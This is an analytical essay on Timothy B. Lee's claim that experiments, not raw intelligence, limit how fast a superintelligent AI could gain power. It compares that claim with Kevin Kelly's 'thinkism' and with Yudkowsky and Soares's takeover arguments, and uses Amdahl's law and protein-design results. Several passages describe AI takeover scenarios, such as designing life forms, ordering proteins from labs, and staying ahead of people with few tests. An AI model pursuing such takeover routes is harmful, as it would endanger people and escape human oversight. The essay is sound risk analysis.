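# Timothy B. Lee's argument that new knowledge requires experiments, not just thinking

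## What does Lee argue, and how does it compare with Kevin Kelly's "thinkism"?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that even a superintelligent AI could not quickly gain overwhelming power, because it would have to learn about the world through experiments, which are slow. *About Timothy B. Lee* lists his earlier reporting for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica and his master's degree in computer science from Princeton. He says in *About Me* that he founded the newsletter in 2023.

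A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good explained why one might arrive suddenly, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design still better machines. Researchers now call this loop, in which AI systems build AI systems that are better at building the next ones, recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by the loop, and a fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or less.

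Part of the loop is already running. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that models at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had progressed about as much in one year as they previously had in two. As Salvaggio reports, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Lee's argument is about what happens after such a process succeeds and a very clever machine has to deal with the outside world.

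### The 2023 essay and Lee's replies to readers

Lee made the argument in a late 2023 essay, "Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world". He predicted "a pluralistic and competitive economy" not very different from the present one, rather than a "singleton", meaning a single agent in control of the world. He wrote that much of the knowledge an AI would need is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations.

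Lee explains his reasoning about knowledge most clearly in a reply about synthetic data, which is text or images that one AI model produces to train another. A reader had pointed out that OpenAI used a captioning model to rewrite the captions in the training data for its image generator, DALL-E 3, and got much better results when 95% of the captions were synthetic. The reader asked whether language models could train one another in the same way and so avoid a shortage of data. Lee answered that synthetic data, "in most domains", can only summarise what is already in the training set. It might help a model absorb that knowledge, which he thought models did badly at the time. As for producing new knowledge, he wrote that "only interactions with the external world can do that". The DALL-E 3 example fits his answer reasonably well, because the captioning model described details that were already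 in the pictures.

The phrase "in most domains" matters more now than it did in 2023. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published in Lee's newsletter, Williams (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and a group of independent mathematicians verified it the next day. This is new knowledge gained without laboratory work. Mathematics has a test that runs inside the computer and reliably separates good ideas from bad ones. Some software does too, because a program can often check another program in seconds, but cell biology does not. Lee's claim is therefore defensible for knowledge of the physical and social world, but false if extended to all knowledge.

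An old saying holds that genius is mostly perspiration, and another reader objected that computers are very good at perspiration because they work perhaps hundreds of times faster than people and do not tire. Lee replied that by perspiration he meant "doing physical experiments or otherwise interacting with the physical world". A million fast AIs might well design a rocket sooner than human engineers could, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

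Lee also pointed to tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but cannot put into words. He told a reader that important information is scattered in small pieces across a company or an industry. An AI could try to gather it by asking people, but Lee thought it would not be much faster than a human, and a firm would probably notice if a stranger began asking its staff oddly specific questions.

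The need for tacit knowledge is a different obstacle from the need for experiments, although Lee treats the two as one. A chemist who measures a reaction for the first time adds to what humanity knows, while an AI that learns how a factory's night shift keeps an old machine going is learning something people already know. The factory's owners can remove most of the AI's difficulty by letting it watch or giving it the maintenance records, but access doesn't help with a measurement that nobody has made. The argument about experiments is the more durable part of the 2023 case, because a company can share its tacit knowledge whenever that is profitable.

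In June 2024 Lee responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, whose "Situational Awareness" essays predicted rapid progress towards superintelligence. In the subtitle of *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, Lee (2024) wrote that he expected no intelligence explosion "this decade—or maybe ever". In his next long article on the subject, he conceded rather more about how intelligent AI might become.

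### The 2025 review: DNA in a week

In September 2025 Lee published *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* in Understanding AI. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. Lee divides their case into three steps: people are on the way to building AI with superhuman intelligence, such systems will gain a great deal of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it for good. Lee thinks sceptics who dismiss superhuman AI as too distant to worry about are "too complacent". He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers cannot reliably train an AI to want what they intend, but he rejects the second step, about power.

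The definition of superintelligence can hide this disagreement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A superintelligence is therefore militarily superior by definition. Lee asks whether a machine that is superior at thinking would become superior in those other areas, and how soon.

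Biology is the test case. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the hard part of custom-made biological technology is understanding "the design language, the DNA and RNA", more than producing the tools. If that understanding comes from thought, a mind that thinks much better and faster should soon gain it. They write that "our best wild guess is that it wouldn't take a week" for a superintelligence to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design genomes for life forms of its own. They describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and infer that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

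Lee answers that nobody gets this sort of understanding by thought alone. He argues that living things are so complex that a designer's predictions will often be wrong, and that the only way to find out is to build the design and test it, which he calls "a slow and error-prone process". He does not estimate how long a superintelligence would need, if not a week. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own figure a wild guess. The two sides disagree about how much of the design language an AI could work out from data that biologists have already collected, and neither the guess nor Lee's reply settles that.

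### Grown and crafted systems

To support his answer, Lee borrows a distinction from the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers failed to craft an intelligent machine, meaning to design one whose workings they understood, but eventually succeeded in growing one. They grew it by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. Nobody needs to understand the result, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares warn that "you don't get what you train for".

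They compare this with evolution. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to escape from predators, yet it evolved because early peahens happened to prefer large tails and the preference reinforced itself. If evolution ran again from a very similar start, they argue, the result would be quite different: "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee says he loves this idea, but he uses it against their own argument. He asks how a superintelligence could quickly invent custom life forms if organisms are among the systems that no one, however clever, can predict.

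The reply is good, but it proves less than Lee thinks. The peacock passage is about forecasting where evolution will go from a given start, whereas designers can choose what to build and keep to designs whose behaviour they can predict. Drug makers have sold human insulin from engineered bacteria since the 1980s, even though no one can forecast how bacteria will evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore hold both of their positions without contradiction.

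The other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, about neural networks, supports Lee more firmly. Engineers can read every number inside a trained network, but they still cannot say in general how it will behave. Complete information about the parts of a grown system is evidently not enough to understand the whole. However, this evidence is limited to human engineers, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about something much more intelligent.

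### Why chess misleads

Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly compare a struggle against superintelligence to playing chess against a machine. Bensinger and colleagues make a similar comparison with Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Lee objects that chess is a poor model of the world. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are so much simpler than those of the physical world that a program can look many moves ahead. A general doesn't know the enemy's full position or everything the enemy might do, and plans go wrong once fighting starts.

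Lee concludes that in many real problems "smarter people can come up with better experiments to try", but the results keep surprising even the smartest. His central claim is therefore that the limit on progress is often the slow and costly process of gaining real-world experience, "not raw brainpower".

A reader of the 2023 essay had already criticized an earlier version of the chess point. Chess also has far too many possible continuations for a program to search them all, the reader wrote, so programs prune the search and rely on rough judgements about which positions are good. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned such judgements from scratch in nine hours of play against itself. Hidden information does not stop a machine from becoming superhuman either, since AlphaStar, from the same company, beats nearly all human players at StarCraft, a war game in which opponents cannot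 see each other's moves.

That much is right, and it weakens Lee's remark about perfect information, but a better version of his point still holds. AlphaZero and AlphaStar practised inside the same game they would later play. Each practice game took almost no resources and ended with a true result, because the programmers had the complete rules. One commenter on the 2025 review said this is how the games differ from biology, where nobody has the full rules in advance. The 2023 critic, replying to a similar remark, said the world does have known rules, those of physics, but granted that they lie so many layers below human affairs that nobody could calculate a society from them. Given that concession, an AI practising on cells or armies would need either real ones or a simulation checked against real ones.

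### Ignorance and unpredictability

The review contains two separate ideas. The first is that experiments can remove some kinds of ignorance. Nobody knows whether a new drug harms the liver until somebody tries it, but the knowledge gained then lasts. The second is that some systems are too complex to predict, however much anyone knows. Lee has this in mind when he moves from biology to wars, elections and cultural change, and suspects that large social systems are "so complex that it's impossible to perfectly understand and control them". Experiments don't solve this second problem. A party that has studied every past election, for example, can still misjudge the next one.

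Curable ignorance causes a delay, whose length depends on how many experiments a discovery takes and how long each one lasts. A better experimenter will need fewer experiments. Irreducible complexity is permanent, but it hampers everyone, and nobody has ever needed perfect prediction to gain power. Generals, for example, win wars they did not foresee in any detail. Lee himself expects future AI to help with winning battles and influencing elections. He denies only that it will have "God-like capabilities" there, which leaves open the possibility of an AI with a large but ordinary advantage.

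People have also built very capable AI systems without understanding them. Gradient descent makes an enormous number of small corrections to reduce a network's error, and it needs no theory of how the finished network works. Plant breeders work in roughly the same way, one generation at a time. Complexity therefore doesn't stop a determined builder who can run enough trials. The constraint is the time and resources each trial takes, which brings the argument back to experiments. Lee's case is strongest when he argues that experiments are slow, and it loses little if he drops the idea that some things can never be predicted.

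### The argument in three claims

Lee does not set his argument out in steps. Put together from the replies of 2023 and the review of 2025, it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Discovery about the physical and social world needs new data from that world.
2. Gathering the data takes time and resources, and this limits the speed of progress. The limit is the experiment bottleneck.
3. So no AI will quickly gain decisive capabilities, meaning abilities that would let it overpower all human opposition.

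The need for data comes from Lee's reply about synthetic data, and the limit on speed comes from the passage about real-world experience. The best evidence for the step to decisive capabilities is in the Understanding AI review. Lee writes there that if a superintelligence really could crack the secrets of DNA in a week, he "might find it plausible" that it would gain a big enough technological lead to outsmart all humans. His confidence that a superintelligence would not gain decisive power therefore depends partly on his view about speed, though he also counts on rival AIs and on the material resources of governments and companies.

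Each claim could be true even if the next were false. Discovery might need new data but very little of it, if the AI had high data efficiency, meaning it could correctly infer a lot from a given amount of data. A field might need many experiments and still move fast if they could run in parallel, but they can't when each design depends on the last result. Slow progress in biology would not protect people from an AI that could do enough harm with existing biology or software.

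### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made a similar case fifteen years before Lee, in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will bring technological progress so rapid that nobody can imagine what comes after it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the Singularity by 2045 and was taking 250 pills a day to live that long, hoping that AI would then cure death.

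Kelly thought an AI smarter than people was probably possible and might well arrive before 2045. He imagined one appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "Not much". He quoted a different story told by believers in the Singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and solves protein folding within hours. It then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

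As with the week for DNA, the hard part of this story is understanding, and the laboratory only has to fill an order that is right the first time. One step in the older story, predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, has held up better than Kelly might have guessed. When Lee introduced his newsletter in 2023, he listed Google DeepMind's predictions of these structures among the advances that had impressed him. But a protein's shape is still a long way from a working machine, which is where Kelly expected thinking to stop being enough.

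"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He calls it "a confusion between intelligence and work". His main example is ageing. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. He also argues that an AI could not achieve working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take "calendar time", because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace.

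Kelly concludes that an AI smarter than people will bring no instant discoveries, either in its first minute or in its first year. His reasons don't justify ruling out the whole year. He says some experiments on organisms take months, or only days, so an AI could run many of them in its first year and learn something from each. His advice to relax also fits awkwardly with his concession that an AI can certainly speed up science, he hopes significantly, and will ask questions that no human would ask. He does not say how large the speedup would be. He thinks curing ageing would still take many generations of experiments. A large enough speedup, however, could turn a century of such work into a decade.

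Lee and Kelly both argue that discovery needs new data and that experiments set its pace. They also make similar concessions that intelligence can speed it up. Lee says smarter people can run better experiments, and Kelly says AI could ask questions nobody has asked. Neither estimates how large the speed-up would be. Lee does not mention Kelly in the 2025 review or in his 2023 replies to readers, and the argument is simple enough that the two could have reached it independently.

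Kelly uses this argument against the hope that superintelligence will soon put an end to death, while Lee uses it against the fear that superintelligence will soon take over the world. This difference limits how much of Kelly's evidence Lee could borrow. Immortality is about as demanding a goal as medicine could have, because proving that a treatment works takes as long as the lives it is supposed to lengthen. A takeover might not require anything so slow to verify. Kelly's examples support the claim that experiments are a bottleneck in research on ageing, but they are little help in estimating how long an AI would need to develop a weapon.

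The two also disagree about how much experiments can achieve. Kelly treats ageing as a problem that people will eventually solve with enough data, so his argument is only about delay. Lee believes that some systems, including living organisms, are so complex that nobody will ever fully understand or control them.

Kelly anticipated the objection that simulations could replace slow experiments. He wrote that people will simulate cells many times faster than life, but will still have to test those models against real cells at the speed of real cells. When he posted *Thinkism* on Substack, a reader replied that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that for anyone with a good enough model "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking", though the reader conceded that a model will not cover everything. Lee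 faced much the same objection about the rocket in 2023 and gave much the same answer as Kelly.

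## Can simulation and better use of existing data replace experiments?

One of Lee's readers argued that physically testing a rocket is only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee replied on Understanding AI that no computer will ever simulate a launch down to the atomic level. Engineers have to make simplifying assumptions to keep the calculation manageable, and he thought they could find out whether those assumptions were right only by running the physical test and comparing the results. He granted that more computing power would mean better simulations and fewer tests, but he thought the number of tests would never fall to zero. The simulated rocket may also differ from the real one. If a supplier gives the wrong specifications for a part, the rocket can fail even if the simulation is flawless.

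The reader answered that engineers can check their assumptions against the huge amount of past data they have. Builders get a skyscraper right the first time without testing prototypes, even when the design is not a copy of any earlier building. An AI could inspect the faulty part or make its own. The reader also asked why careful planning could reduce the number of tests to one but never to none.

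Skyscrapers are a favourable case for relying on simulation and existing data, because engineers have measured steel, concrete and wind for more than a century and can make a building much stronger than the calculations require. They still run small-scale tests, putting models in wind tunnels and crushing samples of the concrete. Past data are less help when a design goes beyond what anyone has measured. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1940, had a far more slender deck than earlier suspension bridges. Its designers had allowed for wind only as a steady sideways push, and four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind twisted the deck until it broke.

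Lee's point fits rockets better, because every kilogram added for strength is a kilogram less of cargo. His supplier example closely resembles a real case. When a SpaceX Falcon 9 broke up in flight in 2015, the company blamed a supplier's strut that had failed at about a fifth of its rated load. SpaceX then decided to test such struts individually, which is roughly what the reader recommended, although that too is a physical test. But engineers can sometimes do without a trial of the whole machine if they have tested the parts. The first Space Shuttle to reach orbit, in 1981, carried two astronauts without an earlier orbital test flight, after NASA had spent years firing its engines on the ground.

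A builder who skips even a single test of a design still tests it in its first real use, and accepts the risk that it will fail then. That risk is tiny for an ordinary office tower and large for a new kind of engine. The reader also pointed out that a dangerous AI could run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people. This point is more damaging to Lee's wider argument than the question of one test or none.

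### Learning more from the same data

Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their book. They accept that even a civilisation of brilliant and very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results", because a good enough thinker may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer.

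They compare software with space probes. Changing a program is cheap, so programmers release something that half works and then repair it. Nobody can do that with a probe on its way to Saturn, so its builders work until it is exactly right and give it instruments general enough for experiments nobody has thought of yet. The number of tests people run depends partly on what a test costs, so current practice is a poor guide to how many a discovery needs.

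Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general relativity. In 1919 Frank Watson Dyson and Arthur Eddington used a total eclipse to measure how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the result agreed with the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say the eight-year wait for this test held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that Einstein was right. Newton's theory gave a slightly wrong figure for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's gave the right one. Scientists gave Einstein little credit for this because the observations were older than his theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

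They are right about Mercury. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number he could tune to fit the planet's orbit, so the old observations were strong evidence. But the figure of eight years needs correcting, because he finished the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published an early estimate of the bending of starlight that was half the correct size. An eclipse expedition in 1912 with good enough instruments would have contradicted him. He found the mistake by further thought, without any measurement of starlight, which is impressive support for reasoning. But even Einstein's published prediction was wrong for four years, and his readers could not have known it.

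The supplement also mentions the satellites of the Global Positioning System. Clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, and engineers launched the satellites with two clock settings, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that ignored it. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to illustrate a general method: a designer who is unsure which theory is true can build a device that works either way and skip the test. In 1977, however, the engineers let the first such clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it drifted almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched on the correction. The flexible design saved them a separate experiment, but they still used a measurement to choose the setting. The method also works only if the true theory is among those the designer has allowed for.

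General relativity may be unusually well suited to pure thought. It is a single law that holds everywhere, so a few precise observations greatly narrow the possibilities. A living cell obeys the same laws of physics, but it was also shaped by billions of years of accidents, so nobody could work out from the laws alone which proteins it contains. An AI would need measurements, either existing or new.

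*Think Twice* (2013), an unsigned blog post replying to Kelly's essay on thinkism, draws evidence from much older history. People in the ancient world had the materials for hot-air balloons, yet the first recorded flight with passengers came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells are only a few centuries old. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. In each case, according to the essay, people already had the pieces they needed, but no one put them together.

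These examples make it likely that today's libraries also contain unnoticed discoveries, but they don't show that the discoverers could have done without trials. The Montgolfier brothers, for example, sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel in a balloon before they let people fly.

*Think Twice* also describes an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of six by seven pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to specify. The essay concludes that scientific breakthroughs might need less information than people suppose. But the participants had far more than 168 bits, because they had already seen thousands of faces, and Napoleon's many times. They only needed the picture to pick out one face from those they knew, and they would have learned very little about a stranger from it. High data efficiency often depends on a large store of earlier data, so it helps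 an AI more in a field that people have studied thoroughly than in a new one.

### When the data fit more than one hypothesis

Better reasoning cannot replace a measurement when the existing data fit two hypotheses equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, makes this precise. For hypotheses A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

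The left side is how much more likely A is than B after the data are observed. The first ratio on the right is how much more likely A was beforehand, and the second compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. More thought may reveal that the predictions differ, or it may give a better reason to favor A beforehand, perhaps because A is simpler. After that, only an observation on which A and B disagree can help decide between them.

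Mercury itself is a good example. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its calculated path when, in 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained this by the pull of an unseen planet. Observers found the planet, Neptune, close to where he said it would be. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess because the same reasoning had worked for Uranus, but astronomers searched for decades and found nothing. The right explanation for Mercury was a new law of gravity. A cleverer astronomer might have thought of that law in 1860, but would still have had good reason to look for Vulcan.

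*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. Suppose, for example, that only one of 1,024 possible causes of a disease is real, and that each test gives a reliable yes or no. A researcher who checks the causes one at a time may need 1,023 tests. One who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining causes needs ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. But no researcher, however intelligent, can guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

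An instrument that records thousands of values at once can yield more than one bit per test, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a fast thinker would have time to untangle complicated results. Real research is usually harder than the example in other ways, since results are noisy and the true cause may not be on the list. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments will be necessary to verify an AI's models. It argues that the AI can reuse the verified parts of a model at enormous speed, much as engineers design large bridges by routine calculation. This is a sound description of how accumulated data make later tests unnecessary, and it fits Lee's view that the tests have to come first.

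### Mathematics without a laboratory

In mathematics, thought and a proof checker are enough. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Long before Alpöge and Claude proved it, computers had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception. These checks could not settle the question, because there might have been an exception among the unchecked zeros, whereas a proof covers every case.

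*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same raw proof. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed that the proof was valid. Two other programs confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already checked that this statement meant what mathematicians mean by it. A valid proof of the wrong statement would have been like Lee's flawless simulation of a rocket with a faulty part, but a careful reading could rule out this error without a physical experiment.

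The proof is not an isolated success. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. But Williams also raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence these results require "doesn't generalize very far beyond abstract domains like math and coding". Even if it does, an AI biologist will not have a program that can certify a new drug overnight.

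On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so at that point the equations no longer describe it. The proof is a discovery about a model of water, and physicists still need experiments to learn how well the model matches real water.

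### Predicting and designing proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a strong example of getting new knowledge from old data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. The system also uses databases of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, so the sequences contain clues about shape that nobody had been able to use fully.

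By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data. The predictions vary in reliability, but for many proteins they are close to what a laboratory would find. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's remark that in most domains synthetic data can only summarise what is already in the training set. The structures may have been implicit in the data, but no one knew them. Lee could fairly answer that AlphaFold depended on half a century of laboratory work. Its reputation also rests on a blind contest in which the organisers compared its predictions with newly measured structures it had not seen.

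By late 2026 general-purpose AI models could do part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, GPT-6.2 scored 93% on a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, against 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. But the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold specialises in.

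OpenAI also worked with a company called Onava to test designs for small proteins in the laboratory. The proteins were meant to bind, or stick, to five chosen targets. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. Specialised models supplied the final sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%.

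A success rate of this kind determines how many designs a laboratory has to make. If each design works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n designs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The laboratory needs 299 designs at a success rate of 1% and 26 at 11%. OpenAI also had its models rewrite the binding loops of six small antibodies, which is easier because it starts from an existing structure. 凤凰网 reports that 128 of 182 designs bound, about 70%, and at that rate the laboratory needs three.

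| Success rate per design | Example | Designs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustration | 299 |
| 11% | GPT-6.2's small binding proteins | 26 |
| 19% | RFdiffusion's original paper | 15 |
| 70% | Redesigned antibody loops | 3 |

The average combines targets with very different results. oaoage lists 18 successes for the target IL-17A but only one for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs against each, the success rates were roughly 28% and 1.6%, and the formula gives 10 designs for IL-17A and about 190 for TrkA. A designer may not know in advance whether a new target will be more like IL-17A or TrkA.

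The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because designs from one model can share a mistake, for instance about which part of the target is accessible. If there is a 10% chance that such a mistake makes every design fail, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however many designs the laboratory makes. If a whole batch failed, the designer would at least learn that something was wrong, whereas further calculation with the same model might not reveal it.

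Better inference therefore greatly reduces the number of tests, but a round of laboratory tests is still needed. The saving in time may be smaller than the fall from 299 designs to 26 suggests, because a well-equipped laboratory can test many designs at once. Binding to the target is an early step. A protein intended as a medicine must also avoid binding to other things, remain stable, have the right effect in living cells and not harm the patient. Later experiments would have to test for these, because OpenAI's tests covered binding.

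## How much could faster and parallel experiments speed up discovery?

Testing many protein designs at once saves time, but most projects also include sequential experiments, where each result decides what to try next. Amdahl's law shows how much the whole project gains when only some of its parts get faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about programs running on several processors, and it applies to any job. If a part takes up a share fᵢ of the original time and somebody makes it sᵢ times faster, the overall speed-up is

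S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ).

In a hypothetical ten-year project, researchers spend four years thinking, three on experiments that could run in parallel, and three on sequential experiments.

| Change (each row keeps the changes above it) | Thinking | Parallel experiments | Sequential experiments | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.7 |
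| Ten parallel experiments run at once | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Half as many sequential rounds | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Instant thought less than doubles the speed, which is roughly what Lee and Kelly argue. Adding robots helps, but as long as the sequential experiments take three years, no number of robots can raise the speed-up above 3.3. The last row fits their argument less well, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds. Intelligence therefore also shortens the sequential experiments, which had seemed unaffected by it.

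The example leaves out two complications. Scientists often think while their cells are growing, and then faster thinking saves less time than the table shows. On the other hand, the law assumes a fixed plan for the project, and a clever AI might reach the same goal with fewer slow steps.

### What makes the slow steps slow

In biology, the pace often depends on growth. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so a single cell needs about 20 days to become a million. The bacterium *E. coli* can do this in seven hours, which is one reason biologists use it when it suits the question. In medicine, the slow part is following patients. A trial to test whether a drug is still safe after five years takes five years, and recruiting more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the trial. In particle physics, the slow part is construction. CERN approved the Large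 Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008.

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow measurement with a fast one. In the 1990s American regulators began to accept a fall in the amount of HIV in a patient's blood as evidence that a drug worked, so companies no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. But researchers knew that the blood test predicted these outcomes only because earlier trials had waited for them.

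Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so faster design could have saved at most two days out of eleven months. Yet the previous record for a new vaccine, against mumps, was about four years. Companies beat it by overlapping the stages of testing, enrolling tens of thousands of volunteers and starting to manufacture before they had the results. The virus was also spreading fast enough for the trials to collect cases quickly. Much of the time in ordinary vaccine development is evidently spent waiting for money, permission and recruits, and a society in enough of a hurry can shorten that wait without any new intelligence.

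### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between Lee's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system, but still expects it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up.

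Amodei argues that a small number of broad techniques, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. A few very able people make most of these discoveries, often several each. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA that gave CRISPR its name, but took about 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. If a lack of insight caused most of that delay, many more first-rate researchers should find such techniques much sooner.

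He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth of the patients. This argument is good for proving that a drug works but weaker on safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, a company must treat about 30,000 people, however potent the drug is. Harms that appear only after ten years also take at least that long to observe.

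Amodei does not expect 100 years of progress in a single year. He thinks that would require too many things to work the first time, because people must repeat some experiments and hardware designs a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Lee makes the same argument, but Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take up no more than a tenth of today's time. Amodei therefore has to assume that AI will remove most of the sequential work in biology. The history of CRISPR makes this plausible for inventing laboratory tools, but much less plausible for developing treatments for ageing.

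In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at the think tank Forethought, argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes as much thought as people do, the combined research effort should therefore rise sharply.

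More research effort doesn't necessarily bring a matching increase in progress, though. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Amdahl's law also applies to extra thinkers, since the parts of research they can't speed up limit the overall gain. The forecast is easier to defend as an average over all technology, because very fast progress in software could make up for slower progress in medicine. But that average would be of little use to a biologist trying to predict how soon the next drug will arrive.

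### Robots and novices in the laboratory

Most measured results from automated laboratories so far show faster data collection. In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported such a result for a machine that makes quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. Earlier machines mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. The new one varies the mixture continuously as it flows through a thin channel and measures it every half second, collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time.

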